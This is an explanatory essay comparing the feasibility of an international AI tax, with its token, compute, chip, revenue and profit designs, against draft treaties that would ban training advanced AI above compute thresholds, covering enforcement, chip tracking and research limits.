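# The feasibility of an international AI tax compared with a global ban on advanced AI

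## What is being compared, and what counts as feasible

States could agree by treaty to tax AI or to ban advanced AI. Under an international tax, several states would charge the same levy on AI, or at least agree on a minimum rate. Under a global ban, states would promise not to build AI beyond a stated level and to stop anyone on their territory from building it. Advanced AI here means systems at least as capable as today's best, up to and including superintelligence, which would be far better than people at almost everything. As of December 2026, states have concluded neither agreement. The question is which one they are more likely to reach, join and keep, and, if it is the tax, whether it would achieve what supporters of a ban want.

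### The two proposals

Governments may soon need more money for people who lose their jobs to AI, just as they lose the tax revenue from those jobs. Saadoun (2026), in *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights*, connects this worry with the growing support for taxing AI profits, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have floated tax proposals of their own. Other supporters care more about who gets the money. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want the tax collected where people use AI, so that countries without AI companies still receive some revenue. *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, a critique from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, distinguishes supporters who want to replace lost revenue from those who hope to slow AI down by making computing more expensive.

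If one country taxes AI and others don't, AI development may move abroad, an effect economists call leakage. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from a technology think tank in Washington, cites leakage as a reason not to have an American tax, pointing out that developers already look for data-center sites abroad, with Brazil and Mexico the newest favorites. But leakage is about as good a reason for countries to adopt a common tax, since a firm can't lower its tax by moving to a country that charges the same.

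Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. They argue that nobody knows how to align such a system with human values, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They therefore want states to forbid the largest AI projects until researchers have solved the alignment problem, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues hope for allies who don't share their main fear, because a halt would also delay mass unemployment and some dangerous military uses. They concede that the political will for a ban does not yet exist.

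An AI tax and a ban on advanced AI are logically compatible. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the computing power that AI companies use for internal research, with a progressive tax below the cap.

### Compute, training and tokens

A treaty on AI needs a quantity to measure. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and compute, which is the processing power of the chips. Many proposals use compute because chips are physical objects that few companies can make and outsiders can measure how much work they do, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to control. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as one multiplication.

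A model uses compute at two stages, training and inference. During training, chips process an enormous amount of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Training uses more compute than any other part of making a model. During inference, the developer runs the finished model, often in many copies at once, to answer users.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above a threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that the industry uses as a standard of comparison, has a theoretical peak of roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. If it ran at half that speed in practice, one H100 would take about 32 years to reach the threshold, and a thousand would take about 12 days. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025,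 so a thousand would have cost about $31 million, a large sum for a university but a very small one for a large technology company.

AI use can be measured in tokens, which are small units of text, often a word or a piece of one. Companies that sell access to language models usually bill by the token. Irwin and colleagues describe the simplest token tax. At a rate of 10%, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens owes the government 10 cents. Developers also count training data in tokens (Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion), but a tax at the point of sale would not apply to those.

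Whether an agreement covers a model's training or its use depends on the unit it taxes or limits. Under a token tax, a laboratory could train a far more powerful model and use it internally, and would owe no tax until it sold access. A cap on training compute would restrict that training but not how much people run existing models.

### Revenue taxes and corrective taxes

A tax's base is what the tax is levied on. For an AI tax, the base could be chips, electricity, compute, tokens, revenue or profit, and the best choice depends on what the tax is for.

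A corrective tax is meant to shrink the taxed activity, unlike a revenue tax, which depends on the activity continuing. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who pointed out in 1920 that a factory owner doesn't pay for the damage the factory's smoke does to other people, and so produces more smoke than is good for society as a whole. A tax equal to the damage from each additional unit of smoke makes the owner take that damage into account. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) applies this idea to AI and adds two uses for the revenue: compensating people harmed by AI and funding the regulators who supervise it.

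Raising revenue and slowing AI call for opposing tax designs. Brookings' *Future tax policy*, which looks for a dependable source of revenue, compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution and prefers taxes on consumption. Someone who wants to slow AI would see the same comparison as a reason to tax compute. General support for "an AI tax" may therefore hide a disagreement about the tax base that emerges only when people draft the text.

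Faivre and Cen also address the objection most relevant to the comparison with a ban, which is that a tax puts a price on harm without forbidding it. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the developer expects to earn $3 billion from the model. A 10% tax on the cost of the run adds $100 million, so the developer still goes ahead. To stop the run, the tax would have to exceed $2 billion, twice the cost of the run, and a tax that high is effectively a ban. Faivre and Cen see a tax's leniency as a strength as well as a weakness, since prohibition may be too strong for many harms. That seems right for water use or electricity bills, but it is much less reassuring when the harm is human extinction, which has no agreed price to put into Pigou's formula.

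### Four tests of feasibility

"Feasible" can mean several things, and a treaty can be feasible in one sense and hopeless in another. Four tests keep them apart.

Feasibility depends partly on whether governments can agree on a text. For a tax, they have to settle the base, the rate and which country keeps the money. A ban requires them to agree on which AI is too advanced to allow, who inspects whom and what would allow the ban to end.

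Participation means whether the states that matter will join. It is best measured by the members' combined share of the regulated activity, since the number of signatures is a poor guide to it.

Feasibility depends partly on whether members comply after joining. A government can sign an agreement and then ignore companies that underpay the tax or hide a data center. Compliance therefore depends much on verification, which is how the parties check on one another.

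The fourth test is depth, which is how much a treaty changes what states do compared with what they would have done without it. A treaty that requires only what states were going to do anyway will easily pass the other three tests.

No single test is enough, as two hypothetical agreements show. Suppose every state signs a 1% levy on AI chips and collects it honestly, and buyers respond to the higher price by buying 1% less. The levy passes on agreement, participation and compliance. But according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, and at that pace four days of growth make up for the lost 1%. Now suppose a few small states, which together hold 1% of the world's AI compute, sign a complete ban and comply with it. The ban is as deep as an agreement can be, but it also removes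 at most 1% of the world total, or less if developers move to states that haven't signed.

As a rough rule, the effect of an agreement is the product of three fractions:

effect = participation × compliance × depth

The levy scores 1 × 1 × 0.01 and the ban scores 0.01 × 1 × 1. If a proposal fails the first test, the other tests are irrelevant because there is no text to join.

The rule fits a revenue tax quite well, because states with half of the tax base can raise about half of the money. It fits a ban badly, because a ban that covers nearly everyone delays advanced AI but fails in its purpose if the one remaining developer builds it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt on others, the next developer would catch up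 in a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, and Scher and colleagues say they don't know how far the frontier then was from superintelligence, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. Participation is therefore a much harder test for a ban than for a revenue tax.

### Who would have to agree

Few countries develop advanced AI, and the United States and China are far ahead of the rest. How far China is behind the United States depends on the measure, as the figures below show. They come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and its study of the Chinese chip designer Huawei, and from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

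| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | Stanford HAI |
| AI revenue of leading firms (OpenAI and Anthropic together = 100) | 100 | about 10 (six firms) | Epoch AI |
| Estimated 2026 output of the leading chip designer, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | Epoch AI |

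South Korea came third with five notable models, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Deciding which models are "notable" involves judgment, so these counts are less certain than the chip figures. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024.

Neither proposal would make much progress without the United States. A tax on AI revenue could still reach most of that revenue without China, although American firms would surely protest at a tax that their Chinese rivals escape. A ban would have to include China, which has a tenth of the compute, produced thirty notable models in a year, and is well placed to continue the work if the Americans stopped.

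Making the chips involves a few more places. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and on fast memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Scher and colleagues rely on this narrow supply chain to make their ban checkable, since inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. The chain makes Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea important in a way that they aren't as developers. Taiwan's role also creates a legal problem, because most governments do not recognize it as a state and would hesitate to let it sign a treaty in its own name.

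One gap in this supply chain is Huawei, which builds its chips through a separate one. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it can use only Chinese-made memory. Smuggling is a bigger gap for now. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Any agreement that relies on knowing where the chips are would have to deal with these smuggled chips from the start.

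A deal that needs so few parties is easier to imagine, but it gives each party something close to a veto. Irwin and colleagues list this among the objections to their own proposal. They cite the United States' threat of tariffs against countries that would not give up their digital services taxes, which fall on the revenue that large technology firms earn from local users. In response, they propose a regional coalition modeled on the European Union, arguing that a large market is harder to coerce than a single government. That could work for a tax on use, since the users are in Europe, but it would help little with a ban because most of the laboratories are elsewhere.

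### Why the evidence is indirect

Neither agreement has a direct precedent. The closest thing to a world tax treaty is a draft framework convention, described in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). A United Nations committee has three years and nine sessions to finish it, along with a protocol on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones. The convention concerns taxation in general and sets no levy on AI. Individual governments have gone a little further. Virginia lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. Virginia could do this without any other country's agreement, so its tax is weak evidence of what a hundred countries would sign.

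Much of the evidence has to come from neighboring fields. Game theory can show which agreements would hold if every government followed its own interest, but the results depend on correct assumptions about those interests. In laboratory experiments, volunteers act as negotiators for small sums of money. Statistical studies compare large numbers of real treaties, but the comparison is difficult because states choose which ones to join. Histories of tax deals, treaties on weapons and pollutants, and pauses in risky research cover cases where the stakes were real but the technology was different. Engineers have studied whether inspectors could detect forbidden training or undeclared use. The newest and most direct evidence is what governments have said and signed about AI since 2025 and what their voters tell pollsters.

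## Designs for a common AI tax

States that want a common AI tax have to decide what to tax, and that choice largely determines which governments get the money. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University paper, lists the options for American governments alone, from water fees for data centers to a tax on layoffs. Five tax bases matter most for an agreement between states.

| Base | Who pays | Where states collect | Who gets the money | What states must harmonise |
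|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip buyers, importers or exporters | Factory or border | The exporting or importing state | Which chips count, the rate, refunds on re-export |
| Compute | Data center operators | Data center | The state where the data center stands | How to count operations, which work counts as AI, the rate |
| Tokens | Companies selling access to models | Point of sale | The user's state | Exemptions, how to locate users, a minimum rate |
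| AI revenue | AI companies | Where customers are, or where companies book sales | The same state | How to separate AI from other sales, size thresholds |
| Profit | Profitable companies of any kind | Where companies book profit, or by formula where customers are | The same state | The definition of profit, a minimum rate, the sharing formula |

### Chips and compute

A tax on chips would be the easiest to collect, because so few companies make them. An H100 costs about $31,000, so a 10% tax would raise roughly $3,100 a chip. But if governments charged it at the factory, most of the money would go to Taiwan, and if they charged it at the border, like a tariff, it would go to the countries that import chips for their data centers.

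Buyers would pay a chip tax only once, when they buy the chips, so it would miss chips already in use. A compute tax would cover those too, since operators would pay for the work their chips do, but operators can move that work elsewhere. Faivre and Cen warn that even a tax on data centers' electricity or water could lead companies to seek the cheapest jurisdiction. A common compute tax would therefore need similar rates everywhere a large data center could go, including countries that have no AI companies but would welcome a data center.

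Governments would also have to agree on which computing counts as AI. Faivre and Cen give the example of a search engine whose results indirectly produce data for training AI models, which makes it unclear whether the electricity used to generate those results is AI-related. A domestic tax office can rule on such cases itself, but treaty partners have to reach the same ruling, or companies will relabel their work to fit the most lenient definition.

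Neither tax base offers much to a country that only uses AI. Its people may pay more for AI services while the revenue goes to the countries where the chips are located.

### The token tax

Irwin and colleagues want to tax AI where people use it, through a percentage surcharge on what companies bill for tokens. Suppose the rate is 10% and someone in Argentina spends $1,000 a year on a model that an American company runs in Texas. The company owes Argentina $100, and the United States gets only its usual tax on any profit from the sale. If the company moves the model to Ireland, it still owes Argentina $100, so it can't avoid the surcharge by moving its servers. This is a large advantage over a compute tax.

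The company sends in the money, but others may bear some or all of the cost, a distribution economists call the tax's incidence. If the company raises its price to $1,100, the Argentine customer bears the whole tax, and the money has passed from Argentines to their own government. If competition forces the company to absorb half, about $50 comes out of its profit. Irwin and colleagues argue that the tax would reduce inequality between countries, but they list this pass-through among the things economists still need to model. Argentina's treasury gains either way, but nobody knows yet whether Argentina as a whole would gain at the expense of American shareholders.

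Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another, to avoid a problem known as cascading. If a software firm pays tax on the AI it uses, and a bank then pays tax on the AI-assisted software, the bank's customers pay a tax on a tax. Their proposal would also exempt AI companies with revenue below a threshold, to protect small domestic firms.

The business exemption fits badly with the main reason for the tax, which is that AI may replace workers. An employer that replaces its call center with a chatbot is a business buying from another business, so the purchase would be exempt. Irwin and colleagues seem undecided about the exemption, since they also worry about companies that run models on their own hardware to escape the tax and want governments to find out which companies use AI labor. That worry makes sense only if at least some business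 use is taxable.

#### Why tokens and not compute

One argument against a compute tax is that it raises less money as models become more efficient, even if their output stays the same. If a company halves the number of operations its model needs to write 1,000 tokens of code for a website, the customer receives the same website and has no more need for a human programmer than before, but the tax raises half as much. A tax on tokens would raise the same amount, so it tracks the economic value that AI displaces more closely.

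This argument works for a fixed charge per token, but less well for a percentage of the bill, because greater efficiency also tends to lower prices. The price of using certain frontier models has fallen by more than 99%, according to *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026). After a 99% fall, tokens that used to cost $1 would cost one cent, and a 10% tax on them would fall from ten cents to a tenth of a cent. Total revenue would then fall unless people bought at least 100 times as many tokens.

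A fixed charge per token would tax the same sentence differently depending on the model and the language, because both affect the number of tokens. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs points out that less efficient models use far more tokens for the same task, so the tax would also depend on which model a business chose. Irwin and colleagues propose separate rates for each family of models, with adjustments for language. Tax offices would also have to check the token counts, whereas a percentage needs little more than the invoice. A percentage looks much easier to agree on in a treaty, even though it gives up part of the argument for taxing tokens.

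In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, US Representative Greg Casar says his token tax bill uses both token counts and AI revenue so that companies can't avoid the tax by redefining a token.

#### Objections to the token tax

Irwin and colleagues take seriously the objection that the tax would drive innovative companies away, and cite evidence that such firms tend to move to countries with lower tax rates. In response, they propose phasing the tax in gradually, starting only once AI profits reach "transformative levels". They give much the same answer to critics who invoke Jevons' paradox, the 19th-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. These critics argue that AI should be allowed to get cheaper and spread because everyone gains from wide use, and that a tax would hold this back. A delayed start meets both objections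 reasonably well, but treaty negotiators would also have to agree on the level of profit or growth that triggers the tax.

Proponents of a common AI tax argue that its administrative cost would be small compared with the tax revenue governments stand to lose, in response to critics who expect the tax to be very hard to administer.

The hardest objection to an international tax is still that the United States or China could block it. Irwin and colleagues cite the European Union's data protection law and its AI Act as precedents for their regional coalition, because the EU adopted both despite American opposition. These precedents are imperfect because the laws regulate how companies behave and don't take a share of their sales. Digital services taxes do take a share, and they drew the American tariff threats.

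### Revenue and profit

A tax on AI revenue is similar to a token tax, but it also covers subscriptions, licenses and anything else an AI company sells. Companies owe it even when they lose money, which is a major advantage. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were unprofitable as of October 2026 and therefore paid no federal corporate income tax. The companies that sell the infrastructure are profitable, but tax breaks shelter much of their profit. Ramzanali cites effective rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, compared with a federal rate of 21%.

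A revenue tax does not account for costs. A 3% tax on revenue takes a tenth of the profit of a company with a 30% profit margin, and all the profit of one with a 3% margin. Companies also bundle AI into office software and search, so states would need a common rule for how much of the price is for AI.

Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that studies how to share the gains from AI, proposes taxing profit instead in *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. The proposal starts from the package of tax reforms that more than 140 countries negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. One part of the package, Pillar One, would let countries tax some of the profit that very large companies earn from local customers. The other part is the global minimum tax of 15%.

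Pillar One applies to residual profit, which is profit above 10% of revenue. Suppose an AI company has revenue of $100 billion and profit of $40 billion. Its residual profit is $30 billion, and the countries where its customers are may tax a quarter of that, $7.5 billion. If 10% of the revenue comes from France, France may tax $750 million, which yields about $188 million at a 25% rate. Windfall Trust would raise the share from a quarter to 30%, 40% or 50%. At 50%, France would get $375 million.

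Windfall Trust would also raise the minimum rate, perhaps to 25%. It estimates very roughly that this would bring in at least $400 billion a year worldwide, compared with an OECD estimate of $155–190 billion for the 15% rate. The highest rate would apply only to the largest and most profitable multinationals, and each country would set its own rates for everyone else. The tax would apply to any company with large enough profits, so it wouldn't require a definition of AI.

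Windfall Trust concedes that companies might split into smaller legal entities to stay below the threshold. It also accepts that tax experts will rightly be skeptical, because American objections have stalled Pillar One and American multinationals are exempt from the minimum tax. It offers the plan as a long-term strategy and hopes that an economic upheaval would make governments more willing to adopt it, as the Second World War made them more willing to create the postwar monetary system. That may be right, but the plan would then depend on the disruption it is meant to prepare for.

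### What to tax as automation advances

In the Brookings article *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide automation into two stages. In the first, AI replaces more and more workers, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Governments then collect less from taxes on wages, which provide about three quarters of American federal revenue.

A formula of Korinek and Lockwood's, which Irwin and colleagues reproduce, shows how far those taxes could fall:

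maximum labor tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε = 0.5, for example, the most a government could raise from labor is 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, and 18% when capital receives 80%. Real governments stay well below these limits, but as α approaches 1, revenue from labor approaches zero at any tax rate.

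Korinek and Lockwood advise taxing consumption at this stage. They approve of taxes on AI assistants, on tokens sold to consumers and on services that robots provide, such as automated delivery. They oppose taxes on owning robots, on AI hardware and on compute, since these discourage the investment that makes the economy grow. They would also tax economic rents, which are returns above what an investor needs to go ahead. If a company would have built a data center for a 10% return and earns 40%, a tax on the extra 30 points doesn't change its decision. They admit that rents are difficult to tell from normal returns. This may be especially difficult in AI, where investors accept years of losses for a small chance of an enormous gain.

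In the later stage, AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest nearly everything in more data centers and power plants, which would leave little profit or human consumption to tax. *Public finance in the age of AI*, the technical paper behind the article, examines what governments should do in that case. Governments would have to tax the AI systems' accumulated resources directly and decide how much to take now and how much to leave to grow. The best rate depends mainly on how willing people are to delay consumption.

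The stages matter for a treaty because the recommended tax policy reverses between them. States that had committed to taxing only consumption would have to renegotiate when AI companies were most powerful. Korinek and Lockwood recommend keeping tax rules flexible for this reason, but flexibility makes it harder for states to rely on one another's promises.

### Why user countries would join and host countries might not

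At a panel on taxing AI during the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in October 2026, Adrian Brown, the head of Windfall Trust, presented a model that assumes AI displaces about 30% of workers in OECD countries over ten years. Government revenue would fall by about 3–4%, or by about 8% if profits also moved abroad, according to a Thai newspaper report, bangkokbiznews' *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ* (2026) ("IMF debates AI tax"). The gap between the two figures suggests that countries that buy their AI from foreign companies could lose about as much tax revenue from profits moving abroad as from lost wages.

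A tax on use would give them some of that money back. For any country, a common tax on AI use changes the treasury's income by roughly

ΔR = tU − τktS

where t is the tax rate, U is what residents spend on AI, S is what the country's AI companies sell worldwide, k is the share of the tax that companies absorb, and τ is the country's tax rate on profits. This assumes that the companies are profitable and that sales don't fall. A country with no AI companies has S = 0, so it simply gains tU.

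Now suppose American companies sell $100 billion of AI services, $40 billion of it at home, and absorb half of a common 10% tax. The US Treasury collects $4 billion from American users but loses the 21% corporate tax on $5 billion of profits, for a net gain of $2.95 billion. If only the United States had the tax, the Treasury would gain $3.58 billion, because foreign taxes would not reduce American profits by $3 billion. These figures are invented, but whenever companies absorb part of the tax, their host country gains more revenue by taxing its own users alone than by joining a common tax.

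A treaty could benefit the host country. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that countries leading in AI might want to shape common rules that prevent both tax avoidance and double taxation. American companies may well prefer a single 10% tax to fifty national taxes with different rates and definitions.

A tax on use still applies when servers move abroad, so a user country such as Argentina could introduce one without waiting for others. It would want a treaty mainly to protect itself against retaliation. A treaty matters far more for a tax on chips, compute or profit, because the taxed activity can move to another country.

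### Different aims, different bases

Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that American lawmakers started choosing a tax before asking what it should achieve. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a Washington think tank, identifies several possible aims: sharing AI's gains more fairly, charging for its harms, and giving the public a stake in AI companies. Charging for harm from data centers would mean taxing electricity or water. Giving the public a stake might mean collecting the tax in company shares, as the law professor Jeremy Bearer-Friend proposes.

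Taxes proposed under the same name may have opposite designs. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) describes a token tax proposed by Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California. His campaign said it would apply to large-scale corporate use of AI and exempt consumers. Irwin and colleagues would tax consumers and, at least officially, exempt business sales. According to Thomson Reuters, Casar's bill would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts.

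Governments would be split in the same way. One that fears unemployment would want to tax business use of AI, while one that hopes AI will make its factories competitive would want to exempt it. A government that mainly wants to slow AI down would favor taxing chips or compute, the bases Korinek and Lockwood most want to leave untaxed.

### The case against any AI-specific tax

The IMF says that tax systems must adapt, but it does not propose an AI tax (Mann, 2026, *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age*). In an IMF note summarizing a workshop of about 50 IMF staff and outside experts, Barhoumi and colleagues advise governments to avoid "robot taxes", tax rents, and strengthen taxes on individuals' capital income. They doubt that higher corporate taxes could fully replace lost taxes on labor, because capital is mobile and countries compete for it. They expect this problem to be worst for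 countries that mainly consume AI, and they call international cooperation on taxation "pivotal". These are their own views, not official IMF policy.

*Taxing Cross-Border Services*, a working paper by IMF economists (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), compares ways to tax services sold online from abroad. It favors broad taxes collected where the customer is, above all value-added tax (VAT), over narrower taxes on gross revenue. A token tax on final users would be collected where the customer is, as the paper favors, but it would be narrow.

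Hebous and Klemm (2026), in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, argue that singling out AI for taxation is inefficient because people always bear the burden of the tax. They too would tax rents. People do bear the burden of every tax on companies, but that doesn't show which people would pay an AI tax. A tax that falls on shareholders of very profitable AI companies is quite different from one that falls on Argentine students.

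Other economists think existing taxes are adequate for taxing AI. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, told Bloomberg Government that governments already know how to tax the income and consumption AI generates, whereas nobody can say exactly what one token or one robot is. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, a paper for the Tax Foundation, also prefers a general shift toward consumption taxes. In the about 170 countries that already have a VAT, a 10% token tax on consumers would be little more than a higher VAT rate for one service.

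Bearer-Friend replies that the corporate income tax already fails to reach large multinationals, so governments need something new even if AI is nothing special. Irwin and colleagues add that current taxes are not neutral, because they fall more heavily on labor than on capital. According to Windfall Trust, taxes take 34.9% of the cost of employing an average worker in the OECD, while the average corporate tax rate is 20.2% and applies only to profit. Suppose a company replaces a worker who costs $100,000 with AI that costs $50,000, of which $10,000 is the AI company's profit. The government used to collect $34,900. Now it collects 20.2% of the employer's $50,000 in savings and the AI company's $10,000 profit, for a total of about $12,100, or less if the AI company is foreign. A 10% tax on the AI would add $5,000 and still leave most of the gap.

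This reply supports a tax on business use much better than one on consumers. It also supports cutting taxes on labor, or raising taxes on all capital, which Gordon and Patel prefer, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's policy observatory. A harm specific to AI would be a better argument for singling it out. Faivre and Cen cite Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that a company which lays people off ignores the customers that other companies lose as a result, so a corrective tax on automation could be justified. Faivre and Cen also cite a study which found that South Korea's so-called robot tax, a change to its tax credit for automation, might be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

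How urgent a common AI tax is depends on job losses that had barely begun in 2026. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, IMF managing director Georgieva (2026) estimates that about 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in advanced economies are exposed to AI, but sees no apparent effect on employment so far. Governments that wait for clearer evidence will know better what to tax, but Irwin and colleagues want the law in place early because a government that draws most of its revenue from AI and little from workers would have less incentive to look after its citizens.

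## Draft treaties to ban advanced AI

A government that joined a ban would have to do much more than promise not to build superintelligence. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has fifteen articles, which cover training, chips, research, inspections and the use of force. Its much shorter predecessor, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed the same training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and would have taken effect soon after two states ratified it. It left the details of inspection and the agency that would enforce the ban to later negotiations.

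### What would become illegal

Under the 2025 draft, anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Anything larger would be illegal. (The drafters' own commentary describes the middle band as needing a report but no approval, so they may not have settled the point.)

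Post-training, which is further training of a finished model, has a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so a treaty could not prevent their use, but it could limit how much people improve them.

The ban would therefore freeze AI at roughly the level it had reached when the treaty took effect. Each year of delay raises that level, whatever numerical limit the treaty sets.

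To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues want governments to find the largest clusters first, because those could be used to break the limits fastest.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Planned date for registering it |
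|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | about 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

The treaty text gives governments 120 days to register all of these clusters, but the drafters' timetable allows two years for the smallest. Under the longer deadline, a cluster of 90 H100s could reach the prohibited level before it had to be registered, since that would take about 130 days.

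Factories could still make AI chips, although the treaty's governing council could cap their output. The treaty's technical body could also exempt activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even from the 10²⁴ limit. Scher and colleagues did not restrict the use of existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. They warn that a model able to automate much of AI research would need controls on its use too. Models have improved considerably since then, so this is probably the most outdated part of the draft.

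### Where to draw the line

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a model fits that definition, so the draft treats any unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, the ban therefore depends entirely on the compute threshold.

Experts disagree widely on the compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals whose rules would begin at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Some of these proposals require only safety measures above that level, but the ten-thousandfold range still leaves negotiators much to settle. Scher and colleagues describe their own numbers as guesses.

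A fixed threshold also loses its meaning as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To remain equally strict, the limit would have to fall just as fast:

L(t) = 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

Here t is the number of years since the treaty began. The limit would fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. After a little over four years it would be 10²², which 16 H100s can reach in a week. The largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to one after about two and a half years, and eventually inspectors would have to worry about home computers. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own.

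Miotti's treaty would deal with this through a yearly conference in Geneva to review the threshold. Lowering the threshold works only as long as inspectors can find ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues would also let their technical body lower the threshold, but they mainly want to restrict research that would make training more efficient.

### Limits on research

The restricted topics include better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many sites, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of these topics governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would stay legal.

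Scher and colleagues think governments could check compliance partly because few people can do the banned research. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, although some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Officials could interview researchers and track where they work. But a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a new approach to AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that such a project would be harder to notice than a large one. This is a serious weakness, because the research limits are the hardest part of the ban to check, and without them the compute limit would work for only a few years.

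### Who would decide

The treaty's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The Council could add members, and it could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. Other states could only make recommendations. Concentrating power this way makes the treaty easier to negotiate and quicker to update, but India or France would have to accept rules that the United States and China could rewrite.

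### States that refuse or leave

States outside the treaty would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could still rent monitored chips in member states. The right to own and make chips would be a major reward for joining.

If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, whether or not it had joined the treaty, members would normally start with sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would let them take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centers. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

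A state could leave Scher and colleagues' treaty with twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be difficult because one departure could restart the race. However, a government unsure about the danger has more reason to stay out of a treaty it can't easily leave. Miotti's treaty would require only six months' notice and a statement of reasons.

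### A staged start

Since no government is ready to sign all this, Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test inspection methods, and in the fourth the treaty would take effect. The last two stages are solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it safely.

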